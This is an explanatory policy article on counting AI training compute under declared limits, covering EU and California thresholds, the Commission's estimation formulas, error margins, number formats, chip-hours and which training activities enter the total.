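# Counting training compute under declared AI limits: definitions, inherited totals, aggregation and netting

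## What a declared training limit is and why its counting rule matters

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computer chips perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have written amounts of training compute into statutes, and researchers have drafted treaties under which states would agree to a limit, an amount of training compute that no model may exceed. To show that it has stayed under the limit, a developer or a state reports a declared total. The size of that total depends on the counting rule, which determines what compute is included, for which model or organisation, over which period, and whose total it counts toward.

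FLOP measures an amount of computation, although the abbreviation is easy to mistake for a speed. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, would be the speedometer reading. The amounts are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the size of a run of 10^25.

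### Where the compute goes

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and training sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. Most of the arithmetic has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model acquires general knowledge by learning to predict the next word across a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples suited to a particular task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Synthetic data is training material generated by an AI model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Inference is running a model to produce an answer, without changing its weights.

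Inference is hard to leave out of a training count. A single answer takes very little compute, but reinforcement learning and synthetic data both involve a great deal of inference, because a model has to generate the attempts and the texts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe the boundary between training and deployment as rapidly dissolving, partly for this reason. For a system with hundreds of millions of users, inference during deployment can use several orders of magnitude more compute in total than training did.

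### Why regulators chose compute

A large part of a compute limit's appeal is that developers can estimate compute before training, when there is no model for a regulator to test. They have to book chips and money for a large run in advance, and can estimate its compute from the hardware or from the planned size of the model and its data. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will pass a given amount of compute. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms, which cannot afford runs of that size. Outsiders may also be able to check compute use, since the company that rents out the chips can see how heavily a customer used them without seeing the customer's code or data.

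Training limits and their counting rules matter because compute is linked to what a model can do. Evidence for the link comes from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers increase compute, data and model size together. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger runs reach lower error. The link between compute and practical abilities is looser. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but that kind of scoring suits a regulator who cares whether a model can complete a dangerous task.

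Algorithmic progress weakens the proxy further. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, the four doublings would mean that a run of 10^25 FLOP could match a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. A fixed ceiling would therefore permit steadily more capable models.

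Developers have also moved effort out of pre-training, the stage for which the correlation is best established. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went into post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. Other systems gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, and a count of training compute does not include this. Erben and colleagues still regard compute as the best proxy available before deployment, and recommend it for the limited task of picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. The law-journal article likewise proposes compute as a filter that triggers further inquiry. Both arguments defend compute as a threshold and apply only partly to its use as a limit.

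### Thresholds and limits

A threshold is an amount of compute above which legal duties begin. Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP, and neither law forbids training above its threshold.

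A training limit forbids training above a set amount of compute, whereas a threshold only triggers regulation. One published draft treaty contains both, though it calls both thresholds. States would regulate systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and prohibit systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, with a review at least once a year because dangerous systems are expected to need less compute over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, has drafted another agreement that would cap training. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be strict. It is a tenth of the EU figure of 10^25 FLOP, which about 30 publicly available models exceeded in April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

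A training limit tolerates less counting error than the EU threshold does. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, the Commission can still classify it as a systemic risk on other grounds, and if it catches a harmless one, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. Under a limit, overcounting stops a lawful project, and undercounting lets a forbidden one proceed unless the agreement has a second test that catches it. Developers also have more to gain from ambiguity in the definition of a limit, because exceeding it rules out the training run instead of just adding duties.

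The number of parties near the line will probably grow. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90 per cent intervals). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects over 200 above 10^26 by 2030. This growth would add to the workload of a regulator that uses a threshold, and one answer is to tie the threshold to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold one order of magnitude below that run would cover a fairly stable 14 to 16 models a year in their median forecast. The same approach would work badly for a limit, because the ceiling would rise whenever somebody declared a larger run, and a breach by one party would loosen the rule for all the others.

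### The political position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no binding limit on training compute between states or between companies. Six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt controls and audits. Dates for those controls followed on 3 December, including a 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The reported terms contain no figure for compute.

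The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for incidents, according to both governments' statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 20 November President Trump announced that he and President Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when they would start or how they would apply. The British government wants G20 leaders to adopt a "compact" on AI in November 2027, but according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, few people know what form it would take.

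Some people who want slower AI development prefer other restrictions to compute limits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, would block the training or deployment of models that pass those thresholds without matching gains in safety, and proposes no specific values. This approach targets what regulators worry about, but it gives up the main convenience of compute, because an agency can measure a capability only once there is a model to test. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

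Anyone who drafts a compute limit now will therefore have to borrow definitions from laws that use compute as a threshold, and those definitions differ.

### Two honest totals for the same work

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published estimates usually count only the final pre-training run, not test runs or later fine-tuning. The EU AI Act uses a broader measure, cumulative training compute, which covers activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

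Suppose two developers do identical work under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but Developer A follows the common usage and Developer B the EU wording. The amounts are invented, though the share for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is close to the one reported for DeepSeek-R1.

| Activity | Compute used (FLOP) | Developer A counts | Developer B counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 1 × 10^24 | 0 | 1 × 10^24 |
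| Final pre-training run | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^24 | 0 | 2 × 10^24 |
| **Declared total** | | **8 × 10^24** | **1.1 × 10^25** |

Developer A is 20 per cent under the limit and Developer B is 10 per cent over it. Neither has hidden anything, and every entry in their records is correct. But even an inspector with full access to those records could not tell which developer had complied until the parties to the agreement settled what the limit covers.

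### The five choices in a counting rule

The two developers differed only over which activities to include. A complete counting rule must also specify the unit, object, period and deductions.

The choice of unit affects which computation a limit covers. The draft treaty with the 10^24 ceiling defines FLOP as single-precision operations, meaning arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Developers now train large models mostly in 16-bit or shorter formats, so on a literal reading the treaty would leave much of that work uncounted. Counting operations at every precision, or setting a conversion rate between precisions, would fix this. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed a related problem by counting integer operations as well as floating-point ones. A rule can also use chip-hours, each equal to one AI chip running for one hour. Chip-hours are easier to meter than operations,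 but newer chips do more in an hour than older ones, so the parties need a reference chip, such as the Nvidia H100, and a conversion table.

The most consequential decision about which activities count may be how to treat techniques invented after the rule was written. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to the weights of the deployed model, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. Under a closed list of activities, a new technique would not count until the parties amended the list. Erben and colleagues also expect any definition to encourage designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose, which is a reason to count by default.

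The object is the model, developer or state that the total belongs to. The choice of object can decide whether a limit is exceeded. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and all the models together took about 1.35 × 10^26. Every model would have met a limit of 10^26 FLOP per model, but the year's combined training would have exceeded the same limit by about a third. It can also be hard to say where one model ends and another begins, because developers update their systems often and build new ones from parts of old ones. SB 1047 addressed this by treating a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

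Some limits would apply to a single training run, others to a year or to everything since a start date, and the choice of period can determine whether the same work complies. Under an annual limit of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could spend 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP on a run from October to March and appear to comply in both calendar years if half the compute fell in each, since each year's total would be 8 × 10^25. A rolling twelve-month window would include the whole run, as would a rule that assigns each run to the year in which it ends. The EU wording raises a different difficulty because it stops the count at deployment, while developers continue training many models after release.

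The last step in the calculation is netting, which means subtracting deductions such as credits, unused allowances and another party's shortfall. A state with a gross total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could acquire 3 × 10^25 FLOP of unused allowance from a partner and declare 9 × 10^25, which is below a limit of 10^26 even though its chips did the same work. For inspectors, deductions have one advantage over exclusions. Excluded compute may never be recorded, but a deduction starts from a gross total, which an agreement can require each party to declare alongside the net total.

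## Turning a training run into a number

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run, either from the chips used or from the size of the model and its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for each approach in Annex A.2. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The formulas serve several thresholds, including 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. Other thresholds help to decide when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties. An agreement with a training limit could use both formulas, but it would have to tighten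 several definitions that matter little for a threshold.

The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025 and does not appear to have revised them. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives them dates in April and July 2026 but describes the same 10^23 criterion, so those dates are probably mistakes.

### Estimating from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

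C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips and L is the time they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieved. Chips fall well short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language-model training between 20 and 60 per cent.

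In Annex A.3 the Commission applies the formula to "Model B", an image generator with one billion parameters (another word for weights). Its developer reported 200,000 hours of work on Nvidia A100 chips, which makes 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds and covers both N and L. The Commission takes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 per cent:

7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

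The Commission rounds this to 10^23. The 50 per cent is an assumption. At 40 per cent, the same chip-hours would give 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the model would fall below the threshold.

If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

### Estimating from the model and its data

The architecture method needs no information about chips. For a standard language model, the Commission gives this approximation:

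C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes during training. The six comes from adding the operations in the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass computes how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations, adding another four.

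The Commission's "Model A" has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Before training, a developer can take P and D from its plan for the run, whereas the hardware method needs a forecast of utilisation.

A rule has to define D as the number of tokens processed in training, counting every repetition. "Model G" was trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission sets D at about 10 trillion and arrives at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If a rule described D only as the size of the training data, a developer could enter 61 billion and declare less than 10^21 FLOP.

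The formula also leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others in the same text. The number of these operations grows with the text's length, but leaving them out rarely changes the total much. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 per cent of the training on texts of 131,000. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent. They recommend a more detailed formula if developers start to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

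### Where the two methods diverge

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail to use both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Some of the difference comes from missing or inaccurate inputs, and some from the methods themselves.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the result can depend heavily on which parameters are counted. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so only some of its parameters, called active parameters, work on a given token. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. For an invented model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^25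 FLOP if all parameters are counted and 3.6 × 10^24 if only the active ones are. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a literal reading of P would therefore prohibit this run, even though it used only about a third of the allowed compute.

Erben and colleagues count active parameters, which is much closer to the arithmetic the chips perform. The Commission's guidelines also contain a more general formula, the number of passes multiplied by the operations in each pass, which gives the same answer. A training limit should define P as the number of active parameters. The hardware method needs no such correction, because inactive experts use no computing time.

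Another difference comes from recomputed activations. Activations are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Recalculating all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the work from about six operations per parameter per token to eight. Annex A.1 allows providers to leave out recomputation, and the architecture formula omits it automatically, but a hardware estimate may include it. A run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the architecture formula would come to about 1.07 × 10^25 if full recomputation were counted. Leaving it out is reasonable, since recomputation saves memory and doesn't add to what the model learns, but the exclusion has to apply whichever method a developer uses.

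Whether a hardware estimate includes recomputation depends on how the developer defines utilisation. Many developers report model FLOP utilisation, which compares the number of tokens processed per second with the chips' theoretical maximum and excludes recomputation. Using this measure makes the hardware method partly circular, because the developer needs the operations per token to calculate it. Two estimates that both use this figure will agree even if it rests on the wrong parameter count, so they are a poor check on each other. Some monitoring software instead uses "utilisation" for the share of time that a chip is busy, and a chip can be busy almost constantly while achieving well under half its peak speed. An agreement that asks developers to report utilisation therefore has to define it.

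Even with a clear definition, a wrong guess about utilisation changes the total by the same proportion. The Commission's "Model H" took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the assumed 50 per cent utilisation. The total would be 2.6 × 10^23 at 20 per cent and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60 per cent. A limit could require developers to use the average utilisation they measured over the whole run, and allow assumed values only in forecasts.

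Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and combine them into one figure. They recommend the geometric mean in the main text of their study but the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower estimate, in the annex. The choice hardly matters for a threshold, but it can determine whether a training run exceeds a limit. If the two estimates were 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.006 × 10^25, which is over a limit of 10^25, and the harmonic mean would be 9.92 × 10^24, which is under it.

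### The 30 per cent margin

The Commission lets providers use any method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. It allows this margin because precise numbers are hard to get, especially before training has finished. Providers must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

Because the percentage applies to the reported figure, the true total can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 times the report.

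| Reported estimate (FLOP) | Lowest true total | Highest true total |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.29 × 10^25 |
| 1.43 × 10^25 | 1.00 × 10^25 | 1.86 × 10^25 |

Under a hard limit of 10^25, a developer has certainly complied only if its reported total is no more than about 7.7 × 10^24, and has certainly exceeded the limit only if that total is above about 1.43 × 10^25. A reported total between those figures is consistent with either compliance or a breach. A developer who reports 9.9 × 10^24 appears to be 1 per cent under the limit but may have exceeded it by up to 29 per cent without breaking the reporting rule. If the 30 per cent margin applied to the true total instead of the reported one, the true total behind the same report could be as high as 1.41 × 10^25.

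Letting developers choose the method makes this worse. Suppose the true total is 1.02 × 10^25, the architecture method gives 8 × 10^24 and the hardware method gives 1.12 × 10^25. Both estimates are within the margin, so the developer could defend either one, and under a limit it would have an incentive to report the lower one. Measurement errors should fall on both sides of the true total, but a developer who can choose between methods after seeing the results will tend to report low.

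An agreement could deal with this by fixing the method before the run starts and comparing the top of the error range with the limit. With a 30 per cent margin, the highest permissible report would be 7.7 × 10^24, so careful developers would lose nearly a quarter of their allowance. A smaller margin for the final report would recover most of it, because by the end of training the developer knows the chip-hours and token count instead of forecasting them. At 5 per cent, the highest permissible report would be about 9.5 × 10^24. The 30 per cent margin could still apply to estimates made in advance.

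### Number formats

Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of bits. A 32-bit floating-point number, or FP32, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits, as Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains. FP16 and FP8 use 16 and eight bits and are less precise, but a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits halves.

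The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. Erben and colleagues recommend the same, arguing that a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. One proposal for international training rules would instead weight operations by format and add them up in "standard FLOPs". The table shows its weights and how many operations in each format a limit of 10^25 would permit.

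| Format | Weight per operation | Operations permitted, weighted | Operations permitted, equal counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 (4-bit) | 0.7 | 1.43 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| FP8 | 1.0 | 1.00 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| FP16 | 1.2 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| FP32 | 1.3 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| FP64 | 1.33 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 10^25 |

With these weights, a developer that switches from FP16 to FP8 can run a fifth more operations under the same limit. That is fair if an FP8 operation contributes about a sixth less to the finished model. If it contributes almost as much as an FP16 operation, the switch lets the developer do more effective training under the same limit. The proposal treats the weights as negotiable and suggests basing them on training runs that differ only in number format.

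Equal counting gives a slight advantage to higher precision, since each permitted operation does a little more for the model. This advantage is unlikely to matter much in practice, because an FP32 run needs about twice the chip time of an FP16 run with the same number of operations. Developers would still choose shorter formats to save time and money, but their declared totals would not fall as a result. Inspectors would also avoid arguments over how to weight operations in different formats. Equal counting seems the better default for a limit, unless experiments show that precision matters more than Erben and colleagues believe.

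Extremely short number formats are harder to handle. BitNet, a design with one-bit weights, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues calculate from energy-use figures that the six in the architecture formula could fall to about 0.16 for such models. A run of 10^25 FLOP by the ordinary formula would then count as 2.7 × 10^23. But this treats a saving in energy as a saving in operations, which is hard to reconcile with their own advice to count all formats equally. A limit that counted every arithmetic operation, including those on one-bit numbers and integers, would avoid the problem.

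Formats also affect the hardware method under equal counting, because a chip has a different peak speed for each format. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in FP16 and about twice that in FP8. If it achieves 6 × 10^14 in an FP8 run, its utilisation is 30 per cent. A developer who multiplied that 30 per cent by the FP16 peak would declare half the true total, so H and U must refer to the same format. Where jobs in different formats share a chip and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format, which may overstate the total but will not understate it.

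### Chip-hours as the declared unit

An agreement could avoid much of this by limiting chip-hours instead of FLOP. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) takes this approach in a plan for verifying a slowdown in AI development. AI companies would log the chip type and chip-hours of every workload, then convert the chip-hours into hours of a single reference chip. The calculation doesn't require utilisation or model details, which developers often regard as trade secrets.

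The drawback is that the amount of training done in a chip-hour varies widely. At 40 per cent utilisation in FP16, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A developer with a limit of 7 million H100-hours could perform 5 × 10^24 operations at 20 per cent utilisation and 1.5 × 10^25 at 60 per cent. Switching to FP8 at the same utilisation would double either figure. A chip-hour limit therefore gives developers a strong incentive to run their chips more efficiently, which would increase the amount of training the limit permits. Under a FLOP limit, greater efficiency makes a run faster and cheaper but leaves its total unchanged. Chip-hours also overstate the work of a party with poor software or unreliable chips.

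The usual unit for converting between chips is the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The same method works for other number formats. The Commission's examples use peak speeds of 300 trillion FLOP per second for an A100 and 989 trillion for an H100, so one A100-hour equals about 0.3 H100-hours. Model B's 200,000 A100-hours would convert to roughly 61,000 H100-hours.

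A chip's ratio to the H100 can change with the number format. For example, a chip might match the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but run no faster in 8-bit, where the H100 doubles its speed. It would count as one H100 in 16-bit and half an H100 in 8-bit, so a developer could declare a million hours on it as either 1 million or 500,000 H100-hours. An agreement could tie the ratio to the format used in the run, or always apply the higher ratio.

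Peak speed also ignores memory and software, which ChinaTalk warns are critical to performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips for inference by memory and communication with other chips as well as speed. Those qualities matter for training too, now that reinforcement learning involves so much inference. A chip with a fast processor and slow memory would use up more of its owner's allowance than its real output justified. Ratios based on measured performance would be fairer, but the parties would have to agree on a test model and on whose software to run, and the results would change whenever the software improved.

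Dean and Larsen ask companies to publish their conversion ratios with each disclosure so outsiders can redo the calculation. Rival states would probably want more, such as a table of ratios fixed in an annex, with a procedure for adding new chips. A FLOP limit could use the same records. Each party would declare its hours by chip type, the number format and the measured utilisation, and anyone with the table of peak speeds could calculate the total.

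Such records still don't show how much of a chip's work went to each job when several run at the same time because, as Erben and colleagues point out, utilisation logs cover the whole chip. If a counting rule includes some activities and excludes others, developers must either run them on separate hardware or estimate the compute each one used from the model's architecture.

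## Which activities enter the total

The final training run accounts for only part of the compute used to develop a model. Developers also generate training data, train other models to score answers, test ideas at small scale and run attempts that fail and are abandoned. Including these activities can multiply a declared total several times, whereas the choice between the two estimation formulas changes it by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

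Three published sets of rules treat these activities differently. The first is the 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium that does not appear to have replaced it. The second is Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines, which explains what the EU's cumulative count covers. Erben and colleagues proposed the third in a study for the Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position. All three concern thresholds, so they could omit activities that a limit may have to cover.

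The table shows whether each activity counts. Where the Commission does not name an activity, the entry is based on the Commission's general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating data used in training | No rule | Yes, unless the data is publicly accessible | No, if the data could serve other models |
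| Generating samples that the developer discards | No rule | Yes, if other samples from the batch go into training | No |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | No rule | Yes | Yes |
| Training a reward model | No rule | No | No, unless it learns alongside the main model |
| Running a reward model | No rule | Probably yes | Yes |
| Abandoned branches | No | No, if only people learn from them | No |
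| Exploratory research | No rule | No, if only people learn from it | No |
| Evaluations | No rule | No, if purely diagnostic | No |
| Safety training | No rule | Yes | Yes |

The Commission also uses a narrower definition for models without systemic risk. For these models, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to weight updates, which excludes compute used to generate data. The cumulative definition in the table applies when a provider assesses whether its model has systemic risk. An agreement that borrowed the term "training compute" from the guidelines would have to specify which definition applies.

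### Counting by default

Erben and colleagues call their presumption in favour of counting "inclusion by default". Under their test, a doubtful technique counts if its computation directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

They apply the test to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations to choose a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the resulting position took about 10^11 FLOP. The search did not change any weights, but the positions it produced reflected how well the program played at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different program. The answer to the second question is therefore yes, and the search counts toward the total.

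Under a rule that covered only weight updates, AlphaGo Zero's developer would have declared less than 0.2 per cent of the compute. At that ratio, a limit of 10^25 FLOP on updates would have permitted 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP of search. The ratio of generation to updates is much lower in ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, where generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. Generation still makes up about a quarter of the total if the developer trains on every attempt, and more if it discards some.

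The two-question test excludes any technique that meets neither of its criteria, however much that technique contributes to the finished model. The Commission's general rule is broader because it starts by including everything that contributes to a model's capabilities and then lists exceptions. A limit needs that broader starting point, since developers will have a reason to look for techniques that improve a model without meeting either criterion.

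Erben and colleagues also propose that developers need not track minor activities in detail if together they use less than 20 per cent of total training compute, although a regulator could still ask for them. They chose 20 per cent because it is about the error that remains after combining the two estimation methods. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent. If a limit let developers leave out a fifth of their compute, a developer that declared 10^25 FLOP could have used 1.25 × 10^25. Under the Forum's tolerance, it could have used about 1.05 × 10^25. DeepSeek-R1's entire post-training, at roughly 20 per cent, would have been close to the higher cut-off.

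### Reward models and other auxiliary models

A reward model is a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. The developer trains it first, often on many answers from other models, and then runs it throughout the main model's training. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, argued in a 2025 article written with people from Google DeepMind that counting rules overlook this work. OpenAI researchers attributed part of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a strong "universal verifier" and reward models.

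Erben and colleagues count the compute for running a reward model, but not the compute for training it if its weights stay fixed while the main model is trained. When two models are trained against each other, as in generative adversarial networks, they count the compute for training both. The Commission leaves out all training of auxiliary models.

One reward model may serve many main models, so a rule that added its full training compute to each main model's total would count the same work repeatedly. This is a better reason for leaving that compute out than the fact that nobody can say how much of the reward model's training ends up as ability in the main model. A limit on compute does not require that calculation, and every rulebook counts pre-training even though nobody can say how much ability a particular day of it adds. An agreement could count the reward model's compute once, toward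 the first model that uses it, or count it only in the developer's overall total.

The Commission's exclusion also conflicts with its general rule that all compute used in training that changes the main model's weights must count. The exclusion applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", so it could cover a model that learns to score its own answers. In that case, training the reward model changes the main model's weights. A limit should give priority to the general rule.

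Erben and colleagues work through a more complicated case, the Tülu 405B model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The model itself and a pool of outside models first answered a set of prompts, and another capable model graded the answers to form the pairs. A frozen copy of the model then calculated how likely it was to produce each answer. Training adjusted the model to favour the better answers, using those likelihoods as a baseline.

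They count the frozen copy's calculations but exclude the answers and grades, although only the answers and grades could help to train other models. The frozen copy and the training that followed used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total of 4 × 10^25. This raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2.

This classification would cause trouble under a limit because whether the compute enters the total would depend on how often a developer pauses to generate a new batch. Some of the excluded answers came from the model itself, as do attempts in reinforcement learning, which count. The main difference is that the Tülu developers collected the answers before training instead of during it. Counting everything that a model or an earlier version of it generates for the model's training would remove the distinction.

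### Generated data and discarded samples

Developers who generate training data usually produce more than they need and keep the best. The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the total, because the developer could not have selected the 10 without generating the rest.

At scale, generating training data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps a tenth of them. Generation takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while training a model of the same size on the remaining trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23. If a rule covered only the samples the developer kept, the generation figure would fall to 2 × 10^23. If the developer kept only one token in a hundred and still needed a trillion, generation alone would take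 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice a limit of 10^25.

The Commission leaves out "experiments in synthetic data generation that fail and whose results are discarded". A developer that keeps 10 of 100 generated samples therefore counts the compute used to generate all 100, but one that keeps none counts nothing. The total also depends on what qualifies as one experiment. A developer that generates ten batches and uses only the last could describe the first nine as failed experiments or as discarded samples from a single project. An agreement could settle this by requiring developers to register each data-generation project before it starts and to count every batch in a project that contributes anything to the model.

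Erben and colleagues would exclude most generated data, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation as part of cumulative compute. They argue mainly that a dataset keeps its value after training ends and can help to train other models, much like text written by people. They also want to avoid treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. And they doubt that anyone could audit the count, since it is hard to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, let alone which model. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that have not disclosed their compute.

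Reusability is a weak reason to exclude an activity from a limit, because developers can also reuse pre-trained models. The concern about outside suppliers is more serious. A developer that buys answers from another company knows how many tokens it received, but not how many operations the supplier used to generate them or how many tokens the supplier discarded. The parties could require suppliers to report the compute used for large orders, or assign a standard number of operations to each purchased token. Without a rule of this kind, a limit would favour developers who buy their data over those who generate it.

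### Whether developers can trace the compute

Before the Commission published its guidelines, companies objected to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* argues that a synthetic dataset is unlikely to enter the final training data in full, and that isolating the compute used for the parts that do is technically infeasible. An entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), attributes the submission to Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economics ministry on 23 June 2025.

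The first claim is plausible, but the Commission's rule largely avoids the problem because discarded samples count too. The developer needs to know only how many tokens it generated for the project and which model generated them, so it doesn't have to follow each sample into the final data. It can log both facts at the time and then calculate the compute as for any forward pass. Without such a log, a rough estimate is still sometimes possible. Epoch AI estimates that the compute for the synthetic data used in Microsoft's phi-4 was about 25 per cent of the model's pre-training compute, and describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case.

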